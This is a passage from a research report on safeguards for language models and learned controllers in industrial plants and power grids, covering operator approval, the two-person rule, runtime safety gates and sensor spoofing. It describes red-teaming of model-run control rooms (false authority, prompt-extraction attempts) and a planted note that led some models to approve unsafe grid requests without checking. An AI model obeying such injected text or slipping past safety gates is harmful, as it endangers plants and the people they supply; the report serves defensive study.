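The fourth claim is that safe parts do not necessarily make a safe whole. In simplified form, Ma and colleagues describe two layers that each do their own job well:

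g* maximises U(g | x)

u* minimises J(u | g*, ŝ)

The upper layer receives an instruction x and picks the goal g* that best satisfies it, as measured by U. The lower layer receives g* and the estimated state ŝ, and picks the command u* with the lowest cost J. Neither layer has to check whether the combination is safe.

The tank that runs dry fits this description. The model cut pumping costs as requested, the PLC held the water at 1.5 metres overnight, and the float switch was in place to stop an overflow, but none of them was meant to ensure the morning supply.

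PLCBench shows that written programs can have the same gap. In one of its simulated processes, the protection against a high level adjusted the flows but not the heater, so the agents could still hold the level and the temperature too high together. The fourth claim is therefore also true of conventional plants, and Ma and colleagues do not count failures in a way that would show whether learned components make the gap worse. If they do, a likely reason is that a model can choose new goals every hour, while the engineers who set the plant's protections considered only the original ones.

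## Human operators and approval procedures as a safeguard

A plant can require a person to approve each change before it takes effect. In the tank example, the model would propose the 1.5-metre target and an operator would accept or reject it. The operator needs information about the plant that does not come from the model, time to act, the skill to run the plant without the model, and the authority to refuse.

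Conventional plants have not always met these conditions. At Natanz, the operators' screens showed replayed readings, so skill and authority could not have helped them. A model that summarises alarms and recommends actions can weaken all four conditions at once.

Operators can easily lose their independent view of the plant when a model summarizes alarms for them. Suppose a fault sets off forty alarms and the model reduces them to one line, "level sensor fault, no action needed". An operator who reads only that line depends on the model for both the recommendation and the evidence for it. An attacker can also plant text that makes the model leave the attack out of its summary, as in the log experiments described earlier.

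The time an operator has to check a change depends on the process and on how often the model proposes one. With a false target of 3.8 metres, the tank takes about eleven minutes to reach the float switch, which is long enough to look at a gauge. But a model that proposes a change every minute would require 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and no operator could check each one properly.

Operators' formal authority to refuse requests can be weak in practice. If they must explain every refusal but no approvals, they will probably approve more. They also need to know who is making a request. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that plants often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes used in social engineering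 of site staff, and voice cloning needs less recorded speech than it used to.

### Automation bias and alarm floods

Automation bias usually means relying too much on an automated system, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem that the system did not flag. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) also uses the term for relying too little. It suggests that over-reliance may have contributed to the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, after an altimeter failed. It also cites evidence that errors by medical decision aids have led analysts to reverse correct assessments.

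The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where specialists did tasks that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. The survey's groups of studies that found bias add up to ten instead of nine, so these counts are approximate. The pattern is encouraging for trained operators, but less so for their use of models that warn of future failures, because most of the studies that found bias involved predictions.

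Alarm load is another problem in control rooms. In the eleven minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, so operators who receive that many have to rely on some kind of filter.

That filter need not be a learned model. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated control room with four groups of 23 people, most of them young and trained in chemical engineering. The groups differed in whether they had alarm rationalisation (which filters out non-critical alarms), on-screen procedures and AI support. This design can separate the benefit of a shorter alarm list from the benefit of AI advice. Measuring automation bias would also require giving some participants wrong advice. The results might not carry over to operators with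 decades of experience.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports a related experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Participants without AI clicked on an alarm and worked through its procedure. Those with AI had a suggestion box that gave a shortened procedure and the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm sounded. An early warning gives operators more time, but they then read the model's diagnosis before there is an alarm to check it against.

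### Running the plant by hand

An operator who distrusts a model needs another way to run the plant. As noted earlier, 15% of respondents could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes an industry coalition that cited this figure when urging American policymakers to prioritise resilience.

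The figure comes from SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), the ninth edition of an annual survey. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 696 practitioners answered a question about sustaining safe production in manual mode without a central SCADA or distributed control system. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and most of the rest did not know, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail.

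The many "don't know" answers may partly reflect who took the survey. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine describes them as IT and security professionals, who may never have operated the plant. In a smaller sample, security chiefs were much more confident. All of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network, 62% by temporarily using manual controls and 38% by running indefinitely on isolated control systems. Their question was easier, though, because it also counted plants that would keep running automatically on isolated systems.

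Other SANS Institute surveys found higher figures for similar abilities. In a survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without SCADA or a distributed control system. In 2023, 56% of organisations surveyed had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. Neither figure is specific to a 48-hour period.

Switching off a model is usually less drastic than losing the whole control system. If the tank's model stops choosing setpoints, the PLC holds the last one and the operator can type in another. Switching off a learned controller that drives the valves itself is more disruptive. Staff who used to do that work by hand, as some did at the ENEOS plant, may get more out of practice the longer the controller runs well.

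Often very few people know how to run a plant by hand. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Leaders said their tabletop exercises required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. SANS recommends testing the plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

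### The two-person rule

For the most dangerous actions, some plants require a second qualified person to agree. This two-person rule protects against mistakes and against a dishonest employee acting alone. It relies on the two people making errors independently.

Suppose each of two operators wrongly approves one bad command in ten. If their errors are independent, both approve one in a hundred. More generally, if each errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

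P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each operator approves a bad command with probability p = 0.1 and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, both approve 5.5% of bad commands. With ρ = 1, both approve 10%, so the second operator adds no protection.

People's errors are never completely independent. Two operators may have had the same training, be equally tired at four in the morning, or be looking at the same false data on a screen. The second may sign off because the first is senior. Still, they have different experience, and one of them can go and check the tank in person.

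Two copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, as explained earlier. Giving them different role descriptions can make their answers differ, but this is a much weaker safeguard than two people with different sources of information. The two-person rule may fail completely against a dishonest insider, because anyone who can alter the model controls both approvals. Giving the copies separate accounts and job titles would satisfy the written procedure but fix neither problem.

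### A simulated control room run by language models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole team of this kind in a simulated nuclear control room. A senior reactor operator has final command. A reactor operator and a turbine operator run the two main sides of the plant, a field operator carries out minor actions, and a safety advisor reviews decisions independently. In each run, one language model plays all five roles.

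The plant is a text simulation with 14 variables, such as pressure and coolant flow. Software tracks six critical safety functions, including core heat removal and containment integrity. An attack counts as successful only if the simulator records one of these functions as lost, so nobody has to judge whether a model's wording was harmful.

Attackers can reach the team by writing as an outsider, impersonating staff, sending documents as a compromised supplier, or speaking through a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators consult. An automated attacker sent up to ten messages per session and received a summary of the effects after each one. Its methods included false authority, urgency, gradual escalation and attempts to extract the models' hidden instructions.

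Fixed software decides how much authority each action needs, based on the type of action, the safety class of the equipment and the state of the plant. Minor actions take effect immediately. More serious ones need approval from a simulated human console that follows fixed rules, and some, such as bypassing a safety system, are always forbidden. The models cannot get around this by labelling a serious action as routine. Lee and colleagues could also switch on ten guardrails, including a two-person check, a check on where messages came from and a requirement to cite a procedure.

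The first experiment compared two models during normal operation and during a small coolant leak, with about 72 attack sessions in each setting. The table shows the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

| Defences | GPT-5.4 mini, normal | GPT-5.4 mini, leak | Claude Haiku 4.5, normal | Claude Haiku 4.5, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advisor nor guardrails | 26.4% | 23.6% | 38.2% | 40.8% |
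| Advisor only | 18.1% | 40.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Both | 1.4% | 29.2% | 43.1% | 33.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. False authority was the most effective method against both, at 37.8% and 54.2%.

With both defences in normal operation, the plant lost a safety function in one session with GPT-5.4 mini and in 31 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the advisor running on Claude approved many requests based on false claims of authority, while the advisor running on GPT vetoed requests of the same kind. An advisor that runs on the same model as the operators can therefore be a useful reviewer, but this is not guaranteed.

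Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can protect one model and harm another, but the evidence of harm to Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak. Adding the advisor to the guardrails in normal operation raised the number of successful attacks on Claude from 24 to 31 out of 72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all settings, the advisor slightly reduced the attack success rate for both models, from 25% to 22% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 39% to 36% for Claude.

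The guardrails reduced the average from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the average was 36.4% without them and 38.5% with them. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude more often wrote harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not classify. They switched all ten guardrails on and off together, so the results do not show what the two-person check contributed.

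### When different models fail

A second experiment replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. Sessions ended in the loss of a safety function 8.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% each for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5, and 12.1% for Gemma 4. Claude had been the weaker of two models in the first experiment but was the strongest of four in this one, so neither ranking is reliable. The rates were lower than in the first experiment, probably in part because a recording cannot respond to what a model does. The replayed sessions were also filtered, and none came from the setting in which GPT-5.4 mini had done best.

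Fifty sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Although Lee and colleagues call the failures nearly disjoint, they overlap slightly more than independent failures would. Based on the published counts, each pair of models failed together in about 2.8 sessions on average. That figure would be about 1.8 if the failures were independent and about 16 if the models always failed together.

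So different models came close to making the separate errors that the two-person rule depends on, at least against a fixed script. But Lee and colleagues ran each model only once on each recording. A second run of the same model might also have failed on different sessions than the first, so the experiment can't show how much of the separation came from using different models.

In principle, a panel requiring all four to agree on every action would have stopped all 50 successful attacks. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because an attacker could adapt to the panel. Requiring unanimity also creates a safety risk. In the coolant-leak scenario, the operators are supposed to start safety injection, which sends water into the reactor, and one mistaken veto would delay it.

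The simulator shows that persuasive messages can cause a team of models with realistic job titles and approval steps to lose a safety function. It also allows hundreds of attacks that nobody could try on a reactor. But the percentages do not estimate the risk in a real control room, which has real physics, automatic protection and trained people. *NRT-Bench* also provides no evidence about automation bias, because the console that stands in for a human is not subject to fatigue, time pressure or deception by a familiar voice. The four models are also small compared with the leading ones.

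### Keeping the operator's view separate

Models could still help operators work more safely. They can process every alarm in a flood, and their performance does not drop from fatigue towards the end of a night shift. Nozomi Networks reports that companies are introducing AI for OT security first where it can reduce the alert burden and help experienced staff investigate alerts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unaided operator misses the cause of 15 in 100 plant upsets and a model misses 5. An operator who always follows the model would make ten fewer mistakes but catch none of the model's five errors. An attacker who can plant text in the model's inputs can choose when it errs, so the plant could have fewer accidents on average and still be easier to attack.

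Operators can keep much of the model's benefit if they record their own diagnosis before seeing its output. The model then lists any alarms that the diagnosis does not explain, so it can still catch one the operator missed. This takes time, so it suits hourly setpoint decisions better than emergencies.

The evidence on the approval screen should come from a source other than the model. For the tank, ordinary software could show the current and proposed targets beside a reading from a separate level gauge, and the full alarm list beside the model's summary. A colleague at the tank is a better second approver than someone looking at the same screen. If that colleague reports by radio or phone, the operator should call back on a known number, because a familiar voice is no longer enough to confirm who is speaking.

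Approvals also have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. According to Help Net Security, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends human sign-off for safety-related changes and automatic checks on the values the model sends. If nobody answers a request to change the tank's target, the old target should normally stay in force, but an emergency shutdown should never wait for an approval.

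Even an operator with an accurate gauge and plenty of time might approve the 1.5-metre target. The gauge shows the current level, and the tank does not run dry until the next morning's peak.

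## Automatic checks placed between the model and the plant

Software can simulate the morning peak before a new target takes effect, which an operator with only a gauge cannot easily do. If the simulated tank runs dry, the software can reject the 1.5-metre target. This kind of check, called a gate, sits outside the model and approves or rejects each proposed action. Some checks also replace a rejected action with a safer one.

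Fighter aircraft already carry such a check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up.

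Auto GCAS worked without any information about why the pilot was flying towards the ground. Engineers can therefore put a similar check between the plant and a neural network or language model that they cannot verify, without having to verify the check again when they replace the model. Du and Chan want every output of a language model to pass through a safety filter before it reaches the equipment. However, most of these checks depend on sensor readings that have not been falsified, and nobody was falsifying the F-16's readings.

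### Limits on values and rates

The simplest check restricts the number itself. With limits of 1.5 and 2.5 metres, the tank's PLC would compute

applied target = max(1.5, min(2.5, proposed target))

so the 3.8 metres in the false work order becomes 2.5. A rate limit restricts how fast the number can change. If the target can move by only 0.1 metres an hour, going from 2 metres to 1.5 takes five hours, which gives somebody time to notice.

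Both limits hold whatever the sensors report, because the PLC compares the proposed target only with fixed numbers and the previous target. An attacker would have to change the limits to get past them, so they belong in a controller that the model cannot reprogram. This does not fully protect the limits, since the Triton attackers targeted safety controllers.

Fixed limits do not account for the condition of the plant, and the 1.5-metre target passes this check. Raising the lower limit to 1.8 metres would leave about 6 centimetres of water after an ordinary morning peak. But an engineer has to know about the peak in advance to set that limit, and a longer peak would still empty the tank.

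### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets an unverified controller run the plant as long as a simpler one could still take over and keep the plant safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2017 paper, describes the parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller, which can be a neural network.

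The decision module must act before the plant breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, the states from which the backup can avoid breaking one later.

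The rule for the tank is that it must never run dry, and the backup runs the pump at full speed. Even then, the level falls by a millimetre every second during the morning peak. With 20 minutes of the peak left, the tank needs at least 1.2 metres of water. A level of 1 metre does not break the rule, but the tank will run dry whatever the pump does.

At each step, the decision module predicts the next state, F(x, u), from the current state x and the advanced controller's command u. If F(x, u) is in the safe set, the module passes the command to the plant. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A plant that starts in the safe set stays there, because every accepted command and the backup keep it there.

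With the 1.5-metre target, the decision module would switch the pump to full speed about two minutes into the peak. The tank would get through the peak with almost no margin, so a real design would switch the pump earlier.

In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single false alarm deprives the plant of the learned controller's benefits from then on. The paper's own design can return control to the neural controller, and it retrains that controller while the plant runs. However, returning control too readily can lead to rapid switching, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out actuators.

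*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that relies on checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. The backup therefore doesn't have to be simple and can also be a neural network. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the checks.

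*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a check as separating the learned controller's capability from its authority. Designers can make the controller as capable as they like, but it can affect the plant only while the check permits it.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield lists the permitted actions for each state. Suppose that once a minute a model sets the tank's pump to off, half speed or full speed. At the ordinary demand of 20 litres a second, full speed raises the water by 18 centimetres a minute and half speed raises it by 3 centimetres. To keep the water below 3.5 metres, the shield permits full speed only below 3.32 metres and half speed only below 3.47 metres.

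Shields can also enforce rules that extend over time, such as not restarting a pump within ten minutes of stopping it. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, and software generates the shield from them. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one.

The shield requires no information about how the learned controller works, only an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argues that such a model is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.

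A barrier function gives a more gradual correction. An engineer defines a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the plant is safe. At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the model's proposal that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The safety margin h can shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step, so it never becomes negative.

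For the tank, h is 3.4 metres minus the water level, with γ = 0.1 and one update a minute. At 3 metres the margin is 0.4 metres, so the water may rise by at most 4 centimetres in the next minute. If the model's command is 50 litres a second, the filter reduces it to 26.7. At 3.3 metres the filter would reduce it to 21.7. The pump slows down as the water approaches the limit, whereas a Simplex design would switch abruptly.

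The guarantees depend on different information.

| Check | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Value and rate limits | The command stays in range and changes slowly | The command alone |
| Simplex | The plant stays in the safe set | The true state, an accurate plant model and a working backup |
| Shield | A bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps | The true state, a model of each action's effects, a safe start and at least one permitted action |
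| Barrier function | The plant stays safe with the smallest change to the command | The true state, an accurate plant model and an available command that meets the condition |

The shield's conditions come from a theorem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). The last condition excludes states in which the shield permits no action, such as a tank with 1 metre of water at the start of the peak.

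### When the readings are false

The barrier filter and the Simplex decision module can work as designed and still act wrongly if the tank's level sensor is inaccurate. If the sensor reads half a metre low, the filter lets the water approach a reported 3.4 metres, which is really 3.9, but the float switch cuts the power at 3.5. If the sensor reads half a metre high during the peak, the decision module overestimates the available water by 500 seconds' supply and takes over too late.

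In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) showed the problem on a real drone. A barrier filter was supposed to keep the drone inside a square six metres across. They falsified a position reading by fixing it at one value, scaling it to a quarter of its value or shifting it by 1.5 metres. Each time, the drone flew out of the square with the filter running.

Their remedy is to allow for every state the system could be in. If the attacker controls at most one sensor, the software leaves out each sensor in turn and works out which states fit the readings from the others. The filter then accepts only commands that are safe in all those states. The drone returned to the square in each of these tests.

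Suppose the tank has two level sensors, reading 2.0 and 3.2 metres, and nobody knows which is false. The secure filter limits the pump to 23.3 litres a second, the most that is safe if the level is 3.2 metres. If the sensors instead read 0.9 and 3.4 metres two minutes before the morning peak, no command is safe for both levels, and the filter can no longer guarantee safety. At 0.9 metres, the pump must supply at least 45 litres a second to reach the 1.2 metres needed for the peak. At 3.4 metres, the filter allows only 20, because the water may not rise any further. Tan and colleagues had their drone stop moving in such cases, but a water company about to face the morning peak has no equivalent fallback.

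The drone test was also easier than a real attack because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. The researchers corrupted only one copy, so the uncorrupted readings matched perfectly. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had developed the theory for linear systems in which attacks leave several possible states.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) takes another approach, calculating the probability that the true state permits each action. If there is a 70% chance that the tank's level is below 3.32 metres, there is a 70% chance that full speed is permitted, and the engineer can require a higher probability before allowing it. This helps with ordinary sensor noise, but an attacker who falsifies the readings can also make the calculated probability wrong.

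### Testing actions on a copy of the grid

A check on a power grid has to work out how an action at one point affects lines elsewhere. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) does this with a network twin, a simulation of the grid that predicts what each action would do. A language model may propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. A gate releases the command only if its format is valid and the twin predicts that the grid will stay connected, no line or generator will exceed its rating, and the number of disconnected customers will stay within limits. Otherwise the gate blocks the command and alerts an operator.

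Rafy tested the design in simulation on a standard 14-bus grid. In the 500 attacked trials, a random program, not a language model, proposed the actions, and its probability of choosing an unsafe one was set to 84%. It proposed an unsafe action in 421 trials. The resulting rate of 84.2% reflects that setting and doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real model.

| Check | Unsafe actions released in 500 attacked trials |
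|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Valid format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| Network twin | 0 |

The count of zero unsafe releases is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges. The same grid model decided which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the gate would release, so the gate could not release an action counted as unsafe. The result shows that the program follows its own rule, which guarantees safety only if every command goes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin predicts the grid exactly.

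Rafy then tested the gate with inaccurate line ratings in the twin. When the real ratings were 20% lower than the twin's, the gate accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions. Even a 5% error led it to accept 10.24%. With a 20% error, for example, the twin may list a line at 100 megawatts when it can safely carry only 80. An action that raises the flow to 90 then passes the check and overloads the line.

Errors of up to 20% in the measured loads had less effect, and the check accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. Rafy explains that errors at different buses can partly cancel, whereas the lower ratings all push in the same direction. An attacker would choose load errors that do not cancel, so 5.63% is not a good estimate of the share of unsafe actions the check would accept during an attack.

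The simulation leaves out voltage limits and sequences of actions, and Rafy invented the line ratings for the test. A digital twin also cannot show whether anyone legitimately wants an action, so a planted request to disconnect a few customers would pass if the grid stayed within its limits.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a grid in which separate learned agents forecast demand, estimate voltages and issue commands, each using the others' outputs. A verifier checks every agent's output, including the final command, against measurements and a grid model, then corrects unsafe commands. In one case, the commanding agent made a unit error that raised a voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05. With the verifier, the voltage at the end of the same step was 1.043 times nominal.

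With GridAnchor, every bus stayed within the permitted voltage range on the test days. Without protection, 0.07% of readings (one per bus per step) were out of range. Simpler detectors did almost as well with the same correction, which suggests that the correction matters more than the choice of detector. GridAnchor mostly missed old messages whose numbers still agreed with each other. It also defends against agents that misreport the grid, by checking their reports against the measurements.

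### Shared-evidence failure

A gate can approve an unsafe action because it relies on the same corrupted data as the model that proposed it, in which case their agreement adds no information. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) calls this shared-evidence failure.

Suppose a solar farm asks to export more power, which will raise the voltage on its line. The limit is again 1.05 times the nominal voltage. The control system reports 1.030, and the twin predicts a rise of 0.015:

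1.030 + 0.015 = 1.045

The result is below 1.05, so the gate approves. But an attacker has lowered the reported voltage, and a separate meter on the line reads 1.040:

1.040 + 0.015 = 1.055

The request should fail. The twin correctly predicted a rise of 0.015, but the starting voltage was wrong, so a more accurate twin would not have helped.

A check can easily end up sharing evidence with the model it checks, as in one published water-plant design. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed ways to drain an overfull tank, with limits on the rate and duration. A forecasting model predicted the level from recent readings. Software then subtracted the water that each proposal would remove and chose the proposal with the lowest predicted peak. On recorded data from the SWaT testbed, with added attacks, this prevented 5 of 15 predicted breaches.

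Gopali and colleagues report that no physically invalid action got through. However, the software always predicts that draining lowers the peak, so it could never reject a permitted drain as harmful. Two of their three kinds of attack represented faulty readings rather than a real rise in the water level. In those trials, the breach counted as prevented may have existed only in the data, and on a live plant the system would have drained a tank that was not overfull.

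### Checking with an independent meter

Xia tested a gate that uses separate evidence in a simulation of a standard 123-bus distribution grid with 26 solar installations. When groups of installations sent requests to export more power, the gate had to predict whether the voltage would stay below 1.05 per unit. The gate had no access to the grid's true state. It relied mostly on measurements at the substation and a few switches, load forecasts, and data the solar installations sent through a vendor's cloud service.

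The simulated attacker controlled the solar data and used the kind of false data injection described earlier, which keeps the residual small. This attack works especially well here because few other instruments measure the same quantities. If the attacker changes a reported power output by 100 kilowatts, the state estimate typically moves by about 99 kilowatts and the residual by 1.

Xia's independent-evidence gate reads four smart meters, the electricity meters at customers' premises, which the attacker does not control. At each meter it requires

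meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

The gate then applies a quarter or half of the request as a probe and compares the measured rise with the twin's prediction. If the twin predicts a rise of 0.008 and the meters show 0.012, the twin is wrong and the gate rejects the rest of the request.

The table gives results for several versions of the gate. The last column covers requests made without any attack.

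| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and residual tests (the ordinary gate) | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Fresh readings from the solar installations | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the state estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
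| The same, with a probe | 3.1% | 22% |

Without the attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in this test. Requesting new readings from the solar installations hardly helped, because the attacker controlled those readings too.

The way the gate used the smart meters mattered as much as having them. Comparing meter readings with the state estimate caught fewer than half of the unsafe requests, because the attacker could concentrate the false data at a few points where the difference looked like meter error. Recalculating the voltage from the meter reading removes the false starting value. Any remaining violation at the metered point comes from errors in the meter and the predicted rise. If the meter reads 0.002 too low and the prediction is 0.001 too small, an approved request can raise the voltage to 1.053 at most.

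Another option was to feed the four readings into the state estimator. Xia adjusted both methods to reject about the same share of safe requests, and the estimator then approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for direct recalculation. The estimator combined the new readings with the falsified solar data, so they typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the true value. Giving every solar reading much less weight reduced the share of unsafe requests approved to 10.4%, but the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust.

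The gate reads the meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. When Xia instead chose the meters with the highest predicted voltage, the attacker could make the most endangered point look safe, so that the gate didn't read its meter. Unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

These are one researcher's results on one simulated grid, and Xia deliberately made the test hard by using 1,654 cases in which the request would have left the highest voltage close to the limit. This explains much of the 22% false-rejection rate, since a small meter error is enough to make such a request appear to exceed 1.05. Xia reports that the meter check almost never rejects requests further from the limit, so an operator could use it only for close cases.

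Frequent false rejections would still be a problem, because people switch off checks that interrupt their work. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

### Attacks adapted to the gate

The 3.1% came from attacks designed to get past the ordinary gate. Xia then designed attacks against the independent-evidence gate. These attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through without tampering with the smart meters.

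The weakness was in the predicted voltage rise. Suppose a solar installation with a maximum output of 1,000 kilowatts is producing 200 and requests an increase of 800. The attacker reports its current output as 950. The twin adds 800, caps the total at 1,000, and calculates that output will rise by only 50 kilowatts, so it predicts a tiny increase in voltage. The gate then adds this underestimate to the correct starting voltage from the smart meter.

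Xia corrected this by starting the calculation from the export limit the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. Attacks adapted to the corrected gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through. They exploited the way some solar inverters adjust to the local voltage, which let false data influence the predicted rise less directly. The same kind of targeted attack got 78% through the estimator that included the smart meters.

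Adapting the attack accounts for only part of the increase from 3.1% to 20%, because on the new set of cases even the attack aimed at the ordinary gate got 11% through the corrected one. Only 1.7% of the most dangerous requests, those that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, got through. A more inventive attacker might achieve higher rates, because Xia's attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 candidate attacks for each case.

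Every input to the gate's calculation, including those used to predict the effect of an action, needs a source independent of the model's inputs. In the tank example, the level reading is correct when the model proposes a target of 1.5 metres, but the gate rejects that target only if its calculation includes the morning peak in demand. If the gate takes its demand forecast from the database that supplies the model, an attacker who deletes the peak there corrupts both the model's proposal and the gate's check. A flow meter on the tank's outlet, with its own record of the past week, would give the gate an independent estimate of demand.

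### Wrong records

Independent meters help less when the grid's records are wrong. Distribution grids carry power on three wires, called phases, and many small solar installations connect to only one. If the records list an installation on phase A when it is on phase B, the twin predicts a voltage rise on A while the voltage rises on B. The records also list each smart meter's phase, so the same mistake can affect the meter meant to check the twin.

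With such errors and no attacker, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recalculating from the smart meters reduced this to 28%, and adding the probe reduced it to 12%. The probe missed some errors because it was often only a quarter of the request, which made the unexpected change in voltage hard to distinguish from noise. A larger probe would reveal more errors, but it could itself push the voltage over the limit.

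Other mistakes in the records were easier to catch. When the records understated a line's impedance, unsafe approvals fell from 24% with the ordinary gate to 10% with the meters and probe. When the records listed an inverter's voltage control as on although it was off, unsafe approvals fell from 12% to 3%. The ordinary residual tests already caught large mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, and meters made no difference in those cases.

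Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong. Fresh data from a solar installation are almost useless if an attacker controls its cloud service, but nearly as good as smart meter data if the only problem is an old record. A smart meter resists the cloud attack, but its data contain the same mistake as the record.

### Language models that check for themselves

Xia also put real language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in charge of the requests. The models could run the state estimator and the twin, read smart meters, apply a probe, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate each request. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, because they used the same estimate and twin.

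With false data alone and no gate, the models caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%. A simple script that relied on the estimate caused a violation every time. The models usually read the smart meters without being told to, detected that the voltages were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. The tools made this easier by labelling the source of each number.

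The result changed when a planted note, purportedly from the company managing the solar installations, said that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in places where the problem did not show. Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to five more violations in 69 unsafe requests.

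When Xia applied the independent-evidence gate to the same decisions, only one of these eight violations remained. The models had already been cautious, so the gate reduced the safe power they released by at most 4 percentage points. Writing the checking rules into the prompt worked less well. When the phase records were wrong, violations fell for Haiku but rose for Sonnet and Opus, although these differences are too small to be reliable. Rules short enough for a prompt were also cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

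In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version they could ignore it, and in the other the grid carried out only requests the gate had approved. When the gate was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them.

Making the gate mandatory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the gate was optional and 12 when it was required, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because the phase records were wrong, so requiring its approval could not prevent them.

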